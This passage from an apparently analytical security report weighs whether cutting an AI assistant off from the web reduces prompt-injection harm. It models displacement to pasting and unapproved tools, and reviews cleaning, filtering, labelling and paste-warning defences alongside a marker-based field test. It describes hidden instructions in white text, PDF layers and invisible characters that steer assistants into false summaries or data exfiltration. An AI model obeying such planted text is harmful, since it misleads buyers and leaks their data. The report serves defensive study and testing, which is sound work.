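However, the right value of *a* will vary by product. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) tested models on conflicting instructions and found that Qwen 3 models tended to follow whichever instruction came later, while gpt-oss models tended to follow the developer's message. With a model like Qwen 3, it might matter whether the officer types the question above or below the pasted page.

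The formula also multiplies averages, which can give a wrong estimate when the inputs are correlated. People in a hurry probably paste more and check less. The jobs they take to another tool may be the largest, with sixty supplier pages instead of three, which would raise k even if the tool were no worse than the old assistant.

### When the restriction makes things worse

The restriction breaks even when R equals 1. With k at 5 and the other data-theft values unchanged, that happens when

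w = (1 − 0.057) / 5 ≈ 0.19

If staff took 19 of the 100 tasks to unapproved tools, the department would be no safer from data theft than before. If those tools were ten times as risky as the old assistant, about nine tasks would be enough to cancel the reduction in risk. If they were only as risky as the old assistant, it would take 94 tasks, which is impossible while staff are still pasting text for 60, because that leaves at most 40.

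Pasting alone can't cancel the reduction in data-theft risk unless models obey pasted text far more readily than fetched text. Even if staff pasted text for every task, every instruction survived and nobody noticed any, R would be only 0.2 with a at 1. For wrong answers, however, R would be about 1.10 if a were 3.5, which is slightly worse than leaving the web on. The 3.5 figure is probably too high, because some of the page-code trials behind it failed for lack of space. Still, an organisation that mainly fears wrong answers has good reason to test its own assistant on the same page, once fetched and once pasted.

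The same arithmetic can help decide whether to ban pasting as well. In the data-theft example, a ban would remove 0.057 of the old risk. It would raise the risk overall if six or more of the 60 pasted tasks moved to unapproved tools, or two or more if k were 5. With k back at 1, the ban would reduce the risk of wrong answers unless 29 or more of the 60 tasks moved.

### Attackers who adapt to pasting

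The analysis so far has assumed that attackers don't change their behavior. *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* (2019) distinguishes two ways they might respond to a security measure. In displacement, crime moves to another place, time, target or method. In adaptation, offenders learn about the measure and change their technique to keep committing the same crime. The paper describes relocating operations as effectively "free" for online criminals, unlike for offenders in the physical world.

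Attackers can also adapt to pasting easily, by moving an instruction from a page's technical headers, which aren't copied, to white text in the body, which is. If every attacker did so, s would rise to 1 and the remaining risk to 0.214 for data theft and 0.67 for wrong answers. Attackers might also plant more instructions once they knew that people were pasting. From that point, they would need almost eight times as many to cancel the benefit for data theft, but only about 60% more for wrong answers.

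An organisation that judges its restriction after a month could see a benefit that later shrinks, since online criminals can recover quickly from a setback. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) studied a police operation against websites that rent out denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with traffic until it stops responding. In December 2022 the police seized 49 web addresses belonging to the largest of these services. Over half of the seized sites returned, after a median of one day. The returning sites attracted 80–90% less traffic, and the number of attacks worldwide fell by 20–40%, but the overall effect lasted about six weeks at most. A second wave in May 2023 made little difference.

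The operators of those sites had a strong reason to react, though, because they had lost their business. Someone who scatters instructions across the web will hardly notice that one company has cut off its assistant from the web. OpenAI doesn't think most users need Lockdown Mode, so there may never be enough restricted users to make adapting worthwhile. The pump supplier is more likely to adapt, because it knows who the buyers are and wants a particular contract.

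### What happens when the police block a crime

Criminologists have argued for decades about whether preventing crime in one place just moves it to another, which they call displacement. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crime harder to commit in a particular situation, such as better locks or lighting. They looked for displacement and its opposite, diffusion of benefits, in which crime also falls in places without the measures.

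Displacement appeared in 26% of the checks for it and diffusion in 27%. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that crime moved to another time in 36% of the checks for that type of displacement, to another target in 33%, to another place in 23% and to another method in 22%. These are shares of checks, not of prevented crime. When displacement occurred, it was on average smaller than the gain from the measure. This is evidence for the weak version of the displacement claim in the first section and against the strong one.

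According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, many studies of crime displacement were too poorly designed to support a confident conclusion, and most could not be used to compare the crime that moved with the crime prevented. Later reviews still mostly agree that displacement is limited. Abt, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Crime, place, policy, and politics*, examined 17 systematic reviews of measures aimed at particular places and concluded that these measures do not substantially displace crime to nearby areas.

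*The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, a review from the British security research centre CREST, found signs of displacement in 38 of the 69 studies that looked for it, or 55%. This counts any sign of displacement, however small, so it is not directly comparable with the 26%. Of the 33 studies that looked for diffusion, 30 found some. CREST also advises weighing the harm a measure causes against the harm it prevents, since the displaced crimes may be fewer or less serious.

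*Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021) describes a large experiment in which Bogotá randomly assigned 1,919 streets to eight months of doubled police patrols, better municipal services, both or neither. Crime seemed to move to neighbouring streets in most cases. Property crime moved most easily, while violent crime may not have moved at all. One explanation Blattman and colleagues offer is that offenders with a lasting motive look for another opportunity, while a crime of passion that the police prevent may never happen. The pump supplier has a lasting motive, which is to sell pumps.

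The comparison has limits. Burglars have to find and learn another street, which may put some of them off, but an attacker can edit a web page in minutes. More importantly, the attacker may not have to do anything when an organisation cuts off its assistant. The purchasing officer moves the attack by pasting the page, for reasons unrelated to the supplier's plan, so research on offenders' choices can't predict how often this will happen.

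The case closest to a human relay in CREST's review comes from the port of Rotterdam. After the port tightened security, its employees became involved in cocaine trafficking, passing on access cards or helping shipments past the checks. The smugglers needed people who were allowed through. Unlike the purchasing officer, those employees knew they were helping criminals.

R leaves out this restriction's equivalent of diffusion of benefits. People were already pasting hostile text into connected assistants before the restriction, and the instructions in that text could use the connection to send data out, which they can no longer do. If data theft through pasted text used to cause a fifth as much harm as data theft through browsing, and the restriction cuts the pasted-text harm by 80%, the reduction is 0.16 of the old browsing risk. That is enough to cancel the 0.157 that remains in the example.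 The restriction brings no similar reduction in harm from wrong answers, because the connection made no difference to them.

### Chip cards and online fraud

Payment cards are a closer parallel, because adding chips to them closed one route for fraud and left another open. Criminals used to copy a card's magnetic stripe and shop with the copy. Chips are much harder to copy, but they don't protect payments made online or by phone.

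Britain began introducing chip cards with PINs in 2004. Whether the change looked like a success depended on when one checked:

- In 2005, card fraud fell by 13% to £439 million, while fraud by internet, phone and post grew by 21%, according to Pinsent Masons' *Chip and PIN hits credit card fraud says APACS* (2006).
- By 2007, total losses had passed their 2004 peak, even though losses within the UK had plunged. Criminals were shopping online and using copied stripes, as American Banker's *Losses Mount As Fraudsters Evade UK Chip Card Protections* describes.
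- Losses fell from £610 million in 2008 to £341 million in 2011. They then rose by 14% in 2012 as criminals went back to watching people type their PINs and tricking them in person, Finextra's *UK card fraud losses rise as crooks go back to basics* (2013) reports.

Not all of the growth in remote fraud was displacement. According to MPA's *2008 fraud figures announced by APACS*, remote fraud rose by 243% between 2001 and 2008, while the value of online shopping rose by 524%. Similarly, staff are likely to paste more into AI assistants every year, with or without a restriction, so a simple before-and-after count would exaggerate displacement.

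Long-run results differed among the chip-adopting countries that King (2019) compares in *The Future of U.S. Fraud in a Post-EMV Environment*. In Britain, counterfeit card fraud had fallen to £24.2 million by 2017, but remote fraud was £409.4 million, 72% of the total. British fraud losses that year were 7.0 pence per £100 spent on cards, only slightly below the 7.4 pence of 2010. In Australia, the rate nearly doubled over the same period. In France, remote fraud fell sharply in 2016 and 2017 as banks and shops adopted stronger checks for online payments, so remote payments needed their own protection.

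The United States, which began to switch to chip cards in 2015, had no immediate surge in remote fraud on ordinary debit cards. Fumiko Hayashi of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City suggests two reasons. Criminals could still use magnetic stripes in shops, so they had less need to move to remote fraud, and the industry already had fairly advanced defences for remote payments. *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates* (Hayashi, 2026) reports that US remote fraud rates kept rising through 2023 and were higher than those in Australia or the European Economic Area.

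The comparison with card fraud overstates the risk of data theft. A card thief could make as much money online as in a shop, but an attacker whose instruction is pasted into a cut-off assistant has lost the easiest way to get data out. The comparison fits wrong answers better, since the pump supplier gains just as much from a false summary however the page reached the assistant. It also fits unapproved tools, which are the part of the system that the new protection doesn't cover.

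The EU's banking authority, the EBA (2025), reports that strong authentication of European payments still works against the kinds of fraud it was designed for, but that criminals increasingly manipulate the payer instead. The customer then passes the bank's checks and sends the money to the criminal, much like an employee who follows advice from an assistant steered by injected instructions.

### Rare large losses

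Counting incidents can give a poor idea of the harm. According to the EBA and ECB's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, fraud accounted for 0.033% of the money Europeans spent by card in 2024 and only 0.001% of the money they sent by credit transfer. But because transfers move far more money, fraud losses were €2.5 billion for transfers and €1.3 billion for cards. An organisation should likewise estimate R separately for each kind of harm and weight the results by cost.

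Suppose that wrong answers used to cost a company €100,000 a year, and that it also faced a 1% yearly chance of a data theft costing €20 million, for an average of €200,000. With the example's values, the average yearly loss would fall from €300,000 to

0.385 × €100,000 + 0.157 × €200,000 = €69,900

or about 23% of what it was. If k were 5 for data theft, the loss would be €149,900, or about half.

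The company couldn't confirm this by waiting for thefts. Its chance of going three years without one is 97% with the web on and about 99.5% with the restriction, so a clean record would be almost no evidence that the restriction works. If a €20 million loss would bankrupt the company, it should give the theft more weight than its average loss alone would justify.

### The value of lost work

If everyone stopped using AI for outside text, R would be 0 and the restriction would look perfect. The formula leaves out the value of the 30 abandoned tasks and the time people spend copying text for the other 60. These losses can be large. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, the mode takes away most of what makes ChatGPT's agent and research features useful.

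If L is the old yearly loss from injected instructions and C is the yearly cost of lost work, the net benefit is

L × (1 − R) − C

Suppose the restriction costs 200 employees 20 minutes each a week for 46 weeks a year, and an hour of their time is worth €50. The company then loses about €153,000 a year in working time. With the original values, the restriction saves about €230,000, for a net gain of roughly €77,000. With k at 5 for data theft, it saves only about €150,000, slightly less than it costs.

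The balance will also differ within a company. Executives with merger plans in their chats have a lot to lose if those chats are stolen, and may not need live web pages very often. The purchasing department reads suppliers' pages all day and may have little confidential information beyond its budget, so cutting its assistant off from the web would disrupt more work and protect less information.

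## Measures at the point of copying and pasting, and how to test them

An organisation that keeps its AI assistant cut off from the web can still make pasting safer. It can clean the text, show employees what the model will receive, label outside text as untrusted, or offer an approved way to read web pages. It can also add safeguards for when employees copy commands from the assistant's answers and run them.

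### Cleaning text and files

Deleting invisible characters is the easiest way to clean copied text, since it takes almost no time and doesn't depend on recognising an attack. But a crude tool will damage legitimate text. Persian and several Indian languages need some invisible characters to display words correctly. Some tools also replace letters that resemble Latin ones, which could garble a Greek supplier's name.

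White text is harder to remove because pasting discards the colour that marks it as hidden, so a cleaning tool has to act before the paste. Browsers usually put a formatted copy on the clipboard along with the plain text, and the tool could read that copy and drop any text whose colour matches the background.

Converting PDFs to plain text before filtering removes the same kind of evidence. In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) generated 29,322 PDFs, a third of them with hidden instructions. Their best detector examined both the file's structure and its text, and had an F1 score of 0.960. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct. PromptGuard, an existing filter, received only the extracted text and missed many attacks. A simpler text-only detector scored perfectly, but apparently by detecting traces of how the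 researchers made the files. The 0.960 score also comes from artificial files, and Thienpreecha and Subramanian warn that it does not show broad robustness in the real world.

Some companies already use "content disarm and reconstruction", which rebuilds an incoming file from its trusted parts and discards the rest. *On the Abuse and Detection of Polyglot Files* (2024) describes a small tool that does this for images. It writes a new image without any extra content before or after the picture data or in the comments. This would remove an instruction in a comment but not faint text in the picture. A rebuilt Word file could also keep its white text, since coloured text is a normal part of a document. There seems to be no published test of commercial products against injected instructions, so a buyer should try a few files with planted instructions before relying on a product.

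Cleaning can also be incomplete. *Exploitation and Sanitization of Hidden Data in PDF Files* (Adhatarao, 2021) examined 39,664 PDFs from 75 security agencies. Only seven agencies had cleaned any of their files, and 65% of the cleaned files still contained sensitive information. The agencies were trying to remove their own traces, such as authors' names, not hostile instructions. But some had cleaned only the surface of the file, and a tool that did the same to a supplier's PDF could leave an instruction underneath.

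### Filters that look for instructions

A filter searches the text for anything that resembles an injected instruction. Kao and colleagues tried 12 scanners from a product called LLM Guard on their doctored README files, and asked six language models whether each file was safe. The table shows some of their results, which they rounded to the nearest tenth.

| Detector | Flagged harmless files | Flagged files containing the instruction | Flagged files with the instruction behind a link |
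|---|---|---|---|
| BanSubstrings, a word list | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| PromptInjection scanner | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 90% | 30% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 80% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The word list caught every instruction because it flagged almost every file, including files that contained words like "test". Kao and colleagues conclude that neither kind of filter is reliable. The results are a little better for a cut-off assistant, because it can't follow a link to an instruction elsewhere. GPT-4o, an old model given only a one-line prompt, caught 90% of the instructions inside the file without a false alarm. However, those instructions told an agent to send out private files, and a line stating that a pump is certified contains nothing comparable for a filter to detect.

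*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) combined cleaning and filtering for software that screens job applicants. The tool keeps only the text a browser would display, removes invisible characters and deletes known attack phrases. In a test on 104 synthetic documents, some with instructions reworded to avoid the filter, 16.7% of the attacks still worked, and all the instructions that escaped detection were in visible text.

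An attacker facing such a tool can either hide the line, in which case the tool will probably remove it, or leave it where a person can read it. The pump supplier may not want to claim a false certificate openly, since customers could hold the company to the claim. An attacker with less to lose could word the line to look ordinary. Kao and colleagues did this, and none of their readers recognised the line.

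### Showing people what the model will receive

A chat box that displays all text in one colour already reveals white text, but only if the paste is short and the person reads it. A better display would also mark invisible characters and show the text that the product extracts from an uploaded file. GitHub puts a notice above files that contain hidden Unicode characters. The notice appears on acodega's *macOS Tahoe 26.4*, an apparently harmless article about Apple's security, so a reader can't tell from the notice alone whether anything is wrong.

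Reading everything would take the officer too long. Software could make an image of each page, use text recognition to find what a person would see, and compare this with the extracted text. Thienpreecha and Subramanian used a similar check to confirm that their planted instructions were not visible. The software could then show the officer only the differences, perhaps one line instead of three pages. But text recognition makes mistakes, and if most of the differences are misread digits, people will stop checking them.

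### Labelling pasted text as untrusted

A label marks where outside text begins and ends, and identifies it as material to work with rather than instructions to follow. Adding one takes almost no effort. A product could offer a "paste as outside text" button. Until it does, employees can put the text in quotation marks and name its source.

The screener in Barach's test was a simple program designed to ignore labelled text, so no attack succeeded once the résumé was inside a labelled block. Real models are less dependable. In *Silent Egress*, marking the page as untrusted did not stop any leaks, and plain warnings helped in only a minority of the comparisons by Gros and Gleave.

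Labels are more useful when ordinary software acts on them. Once a chat contains text labelled as external, the product could switch off memory and stop displaying links for the rest of that chat. The model might still obey the supplier's line, but it couldn't save a false note or offer a link containing the budget.

### An approved way to read outside pages

People may paste less and switch to unapproved tools less if the organisation gives them a convenient alternative, such as a reading service on a separate machine with no company data. When the officer enters the address of a supplier's page, the service fetches the page, keeps the visible text, removes invisible characters, and passes the result to the assistant with a label. The officer chooses the address, so a steered model can't add private data to it unless the officer enters a link the model suggested.

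*Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026) describes a test system in which researchers can turn such steps on and off separately. One option limits the model's answers to quoted passages with citations, so the officer could click on the claim about certification and see the line it cites. If the answer leaves out a surcharge, however, there is no claim to click on, so citations can't reveal the omission.

How much such a service helps depends on the type of harm. In the data-theft example from the previous section, the remaining risk was 0.16 of the old risk, mostly because people took 10 of 100 tasks to unapproved tools. If the service brought back five of those tasks, the remaining risk would fall to 0.11, even if using it were no safer than pasting. A cleaning tool that removed half the instructions in pasted text would lower the risk only to 0.13. For wrong answers, the cleaning tool would help more,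 lowering the remaining risk from 0.39 to 0.24, while the service would lower it only to 0.36.

The service won't reach pages that need a login, such as a supplier's customer portal. People will keep pasting from those, so the organisation would still need a tool to clean pasted text.

### Warnings on pasted commands

In macOS 26.4, released on 24 March 2026, Apple added a warning for people who paste text into Terminal, the Mac program for typing commands. The warning is headed "Possible malware, Paste blocked" and has a "Paste Anyway" button. It lists websites and "chat agents" among the places where scammers offer commands to paste, according to Help Net Security's *Apple counters ClickFix attacks with macOS Terminal warning*.

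Some early reports described the warning as a scan of the command. In fact it appears whatever the text contains, according to Apple's *Terminal and script protections*, provided that three conditions hold:

- the person has not opened Terminal for more than 30 days;
- the Mac has no common programming tools on it;
- the text comes from certain programs, including popular browsers, email and messaging apps.

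These conditions should keep false alarms rare, but they exclude people who do technical work, who are the most likely to ask an assistant for commands. acodega also reports that clicking "Paste Anyway" once disables the warning permanently. A separate protection checks what a pasted command does and blocks the command if it contacts a known malicious site. MacRumors' *Apple Details Terminal Anti-Scam Warning in macOS* (2026) reports that users cannot override this block.

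In February, Patrick Wardle had added a broader warning to BlockBlock, a free Mac tool. The tool pauses the terminal program at every keyboard paste and shows the person what is on the clipboard, as Wardle (2026) explains in *ClickFix: Stopped at ⌘+V*. It misses text pasted with the mouse. To limit alerts, it lets people approve further pastes in the same window.

Since October 2026, Google Chrome has checked text as the user copies it if the text resembles a ClickFix command. Chrome removes personal information, sends the text to Google's Safe Browsing service, and warns the user if the service classifies the command as dangerous (The Hacker News, *Google Chrome Adds ClickFix Warnings to Stop Users From Running Malicious Commands*, 2026). The check could catch a command in an assistant's answer if the employee uses the assistant in Chrome, but not if they use a desktop app.

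Only people who have turned on Enhanced Protection, an optional mode, get this check. *Chrome adds suspicious-site warnings for 1 billion Enhanced Protection users* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google counted over a billion of them in 2025. These users give up some privacy, because what they copy may now leave their computer, as *Chrome can now share your clipboard data with Google servers* (Gangwar, 2026) points out. An organisation that restricted its assistant to keep data in should consider this before turning the mode on for everyone.

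Browsers have an older guard for the developer console, where programmers can run code on the current page. Chrome and Firefox make a first-time user type "allow pasting" before the console accepts pasted code. Typing a phrase takes more thought than clicking a button, but a scammer can include that step in the instructions.

### The move from Terminal to Script Editor

Fifteen days after Apple released its Terminal warning, the security company Jamf reported an attack that avoided Terminal. *ClickFix technique uses Script Editor instead of Terminal on macOS* (Xhaflaire, 2026) describes a fake Apple page about freeing disk space. When the visitor clicks a button, the browser asks for permission to open Script Editor, a Mac program for automating tasks. The script is already filled in, so the visitor only has to run it. It installs Atomic Stealer, a password-stealing program that criminals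 had also spread through Terminal.

This looks like small-scale displacement, but the timing doesn't prove that Apple's change caused the move, because criminals had already used Script Editor to deliver malware. The report also doesn't show how many attackers moved and how many gave up, which we would need to know to estimate the share displaced.

Infosecurity Magazine's *ClickFix Now Cybercriminals' Favorite Malware Delivery Technique* reports that ClickFix was the leading way of delivering malware between March and May 2026. That ranking is weak evidence of whether Apple's warning worked, because it includes attacks on Windows, which the warning could not affect. Attackers using the new route also face other defenses. On macOS 26.4, Script Editor shows a further warning about an unidentified developer, and Apple scans scripts for known malware.

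An organisation's advice about one program goes out of date quickly. Employees who have learned only to avoid pasting into Terminal may still run a script in another window.

### How many people heed a warning

There seem to be no published figures on how many people stop when they see Apple's or Google's warning. Google says that Enhanced Protection makes users ten times safer than standard protection does, but Hesse (2026) notes in *Google Chrome verbessert Schutz vor Phishing und Online-Betrug* that this figure compares the average number of warnings shown, not attacks prevented.

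The nearest evidence is from a role-playing experiment about email. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) found that a security warning significantly reduced the number of people who said they would click on a phishing link. It is easier to say in a survey that you wouldn't click than to resist a real email. According to the paper, people who see many false alerts may also start to ignore the warnings.

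A warning also doesn't change the habit that makes ClickFix possible. The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2026) argues that search engines and AI assistants have taught Mac users to solve problems by pasting commands they can't read, when menus and settings would often work. An organisation can counter this habit by configuring its assistant to explain repairs through menus and to give commands only to technical staff. The purchasing officer would then have reason to suspect any command the assistant produced.

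### A test with harmless markers

None of the published results can tell an organisation how its own staff and assistant will behave. It can find out by planting harmless instructions in documents, much as the ICML organisers did. The instruction, or marker, asks any AI system to include a meaningless reference code in its answer. The test could run as follows:

1. Write offers from invented suppliers and put them on web pages that the organisation controls. Nobody can then place a real order because of the test, and the pages contain nothing confidential.
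2. Hide a marker in each offer, using white text in some and a PDF layer or plain view in others. Draw a different code for each offer from a very large set, so that a match can't be a coincidence.
3. Check every document. Thienpreecha and Subramanian required the marker to be absent from the clean copy and present in the planted one, and ran at least two extraction methods. Then give the documents to the approved assistant to see how often it obeys.
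4. Assign people at random to keep web access or lose it, and ask both groups to compare the offers as they normally would. If the organisation is introducing the restriction gradually, the first group simply loses web access later.
5. Count how many markers reach the model, how many it obeys, and how many codes remain in the finished comparisons. Record how long the work took and how many offers each person compared, because people who give up will also lower the count.

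Tests of these measures should log every stage. In the company experiment reported in *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), nobody recorded when employees opened a fake email, so the researchers couldn't calculate how many of those who opened one went on to click. The company also put warnings on the fake emails but not on suspicious real ones, which could have taught people that a warning meant the email was part of an exercise. A cleaning tool or display under test should therefore appear on ordinary documents as well.

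Because a reference code is an easy request, some offers should instead contain an instruction to leave out an invented surcharge. To test the outward relay, the organisation can use a marker that instructs the model to add a link to a page the organisation owns. The page explains the test to anyone who clicks the link.

The approved assistant's logs don't record the use of unapproved tools, but a hidden code can reveal it. People can't copy out a code they haven't seen, so if it appears in a finished comparison but not in the assistant's logs, another AI tool probably produced it. If the web server receives a request from an AI company's software for a page that only the restricted group knows about, someone has probably given the address to an assistant with web access or switched the restriction off. Both methods miss people who paste into another tool and then rewrite the answer, so an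 anonymous survey should accompany them.

Telling people exactly what to look for would spoil the test, but the organisation doesn't have to deceive them completely. Kao and colleagues described their study as a review for clarity, obtained informed consent, kept the results anonymous, and had an ethics board review the plan. The organisation can announce that it will test how people use AI during the next three months, let them opt out, and promise not to discipline anyone over the results. It can search the logs only for the codes, without reading people's chats. The announcement may make everyone more careful, but it affects both groups, so the comparison between them is still fair.

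### How many people the test needs

Suppose the organisation expects codes to remain in 20% of comparisons with web access and 10% without it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.2 − 0.1)² = 196 tasks

This assumes that the tasks are independent, but someone who pastes one document carelessly will probably do the same with the next. If each person does four tasks and the correlation between one person's results is 0.2, the number of tasks must be multiplied by 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6. Each group then needs 314 tasks, or 79 people. Assigning whole teams instead of individuals would require more, because colleagues copy each other's habits.

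Testing for rare outcomes requires far larger groups. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1% would take about 2,300 tasks in each group, even before this adjustment. A small firm that finds no codes in 60 independent tasks can conclude only that the true rate is probably below 5%.

The next table shows invented results for 79 people in each group, with four tasks each.

| Stage | With web access | Without web access |
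|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 316 | 316 |
| Marker reached the approved assistant | 190 | 95 |
| Approved assistant obeyed | 130 | 60 |
| Code from the approved assistant left in finished work | 60 | 20 |
| Code in finished work with no trace in the logs | 3 | 12 |

If we counted only the codes recorded in the approved assistant's logs, the restriction would appear to have cut the number in finished work by two thirds, from 60 to 20. When we include the codes missing from the logs, the number fell by only about half, from 63 to 32. The ratio of 32 to 63 is a rough estimate of the remaining risk of wrong answers. It would overstate the remaining risk of data theft through the approved assistant, but perhaps not through the tools that produced the 12 codes missing from the logs.

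### Signs that a restriction is failing

Between tests, an organisation can watch for changes that suggest people are working around the restriction:

- uploads and long pastes rise faster in restricted teams than in others;
- people often switch the restriction off for single chats, or ask for exceptions;
- use of the approved assistant falls while network traffic to other AI services grows;
- the software blocks more outgoing requests, which may mean that more injected instructions are reaching the model;
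- buyers compare fewer suppliers, or take longer over each comparison.

An increase in uploads alone is a weak sign of failure. It is more serious if users often switch the restriction off or if traffic to other AI services grows, because either can bring back the connections that the restriction removed. To judge any of these changes, the organisation needs figures from before the restriction, including at least one busy month.
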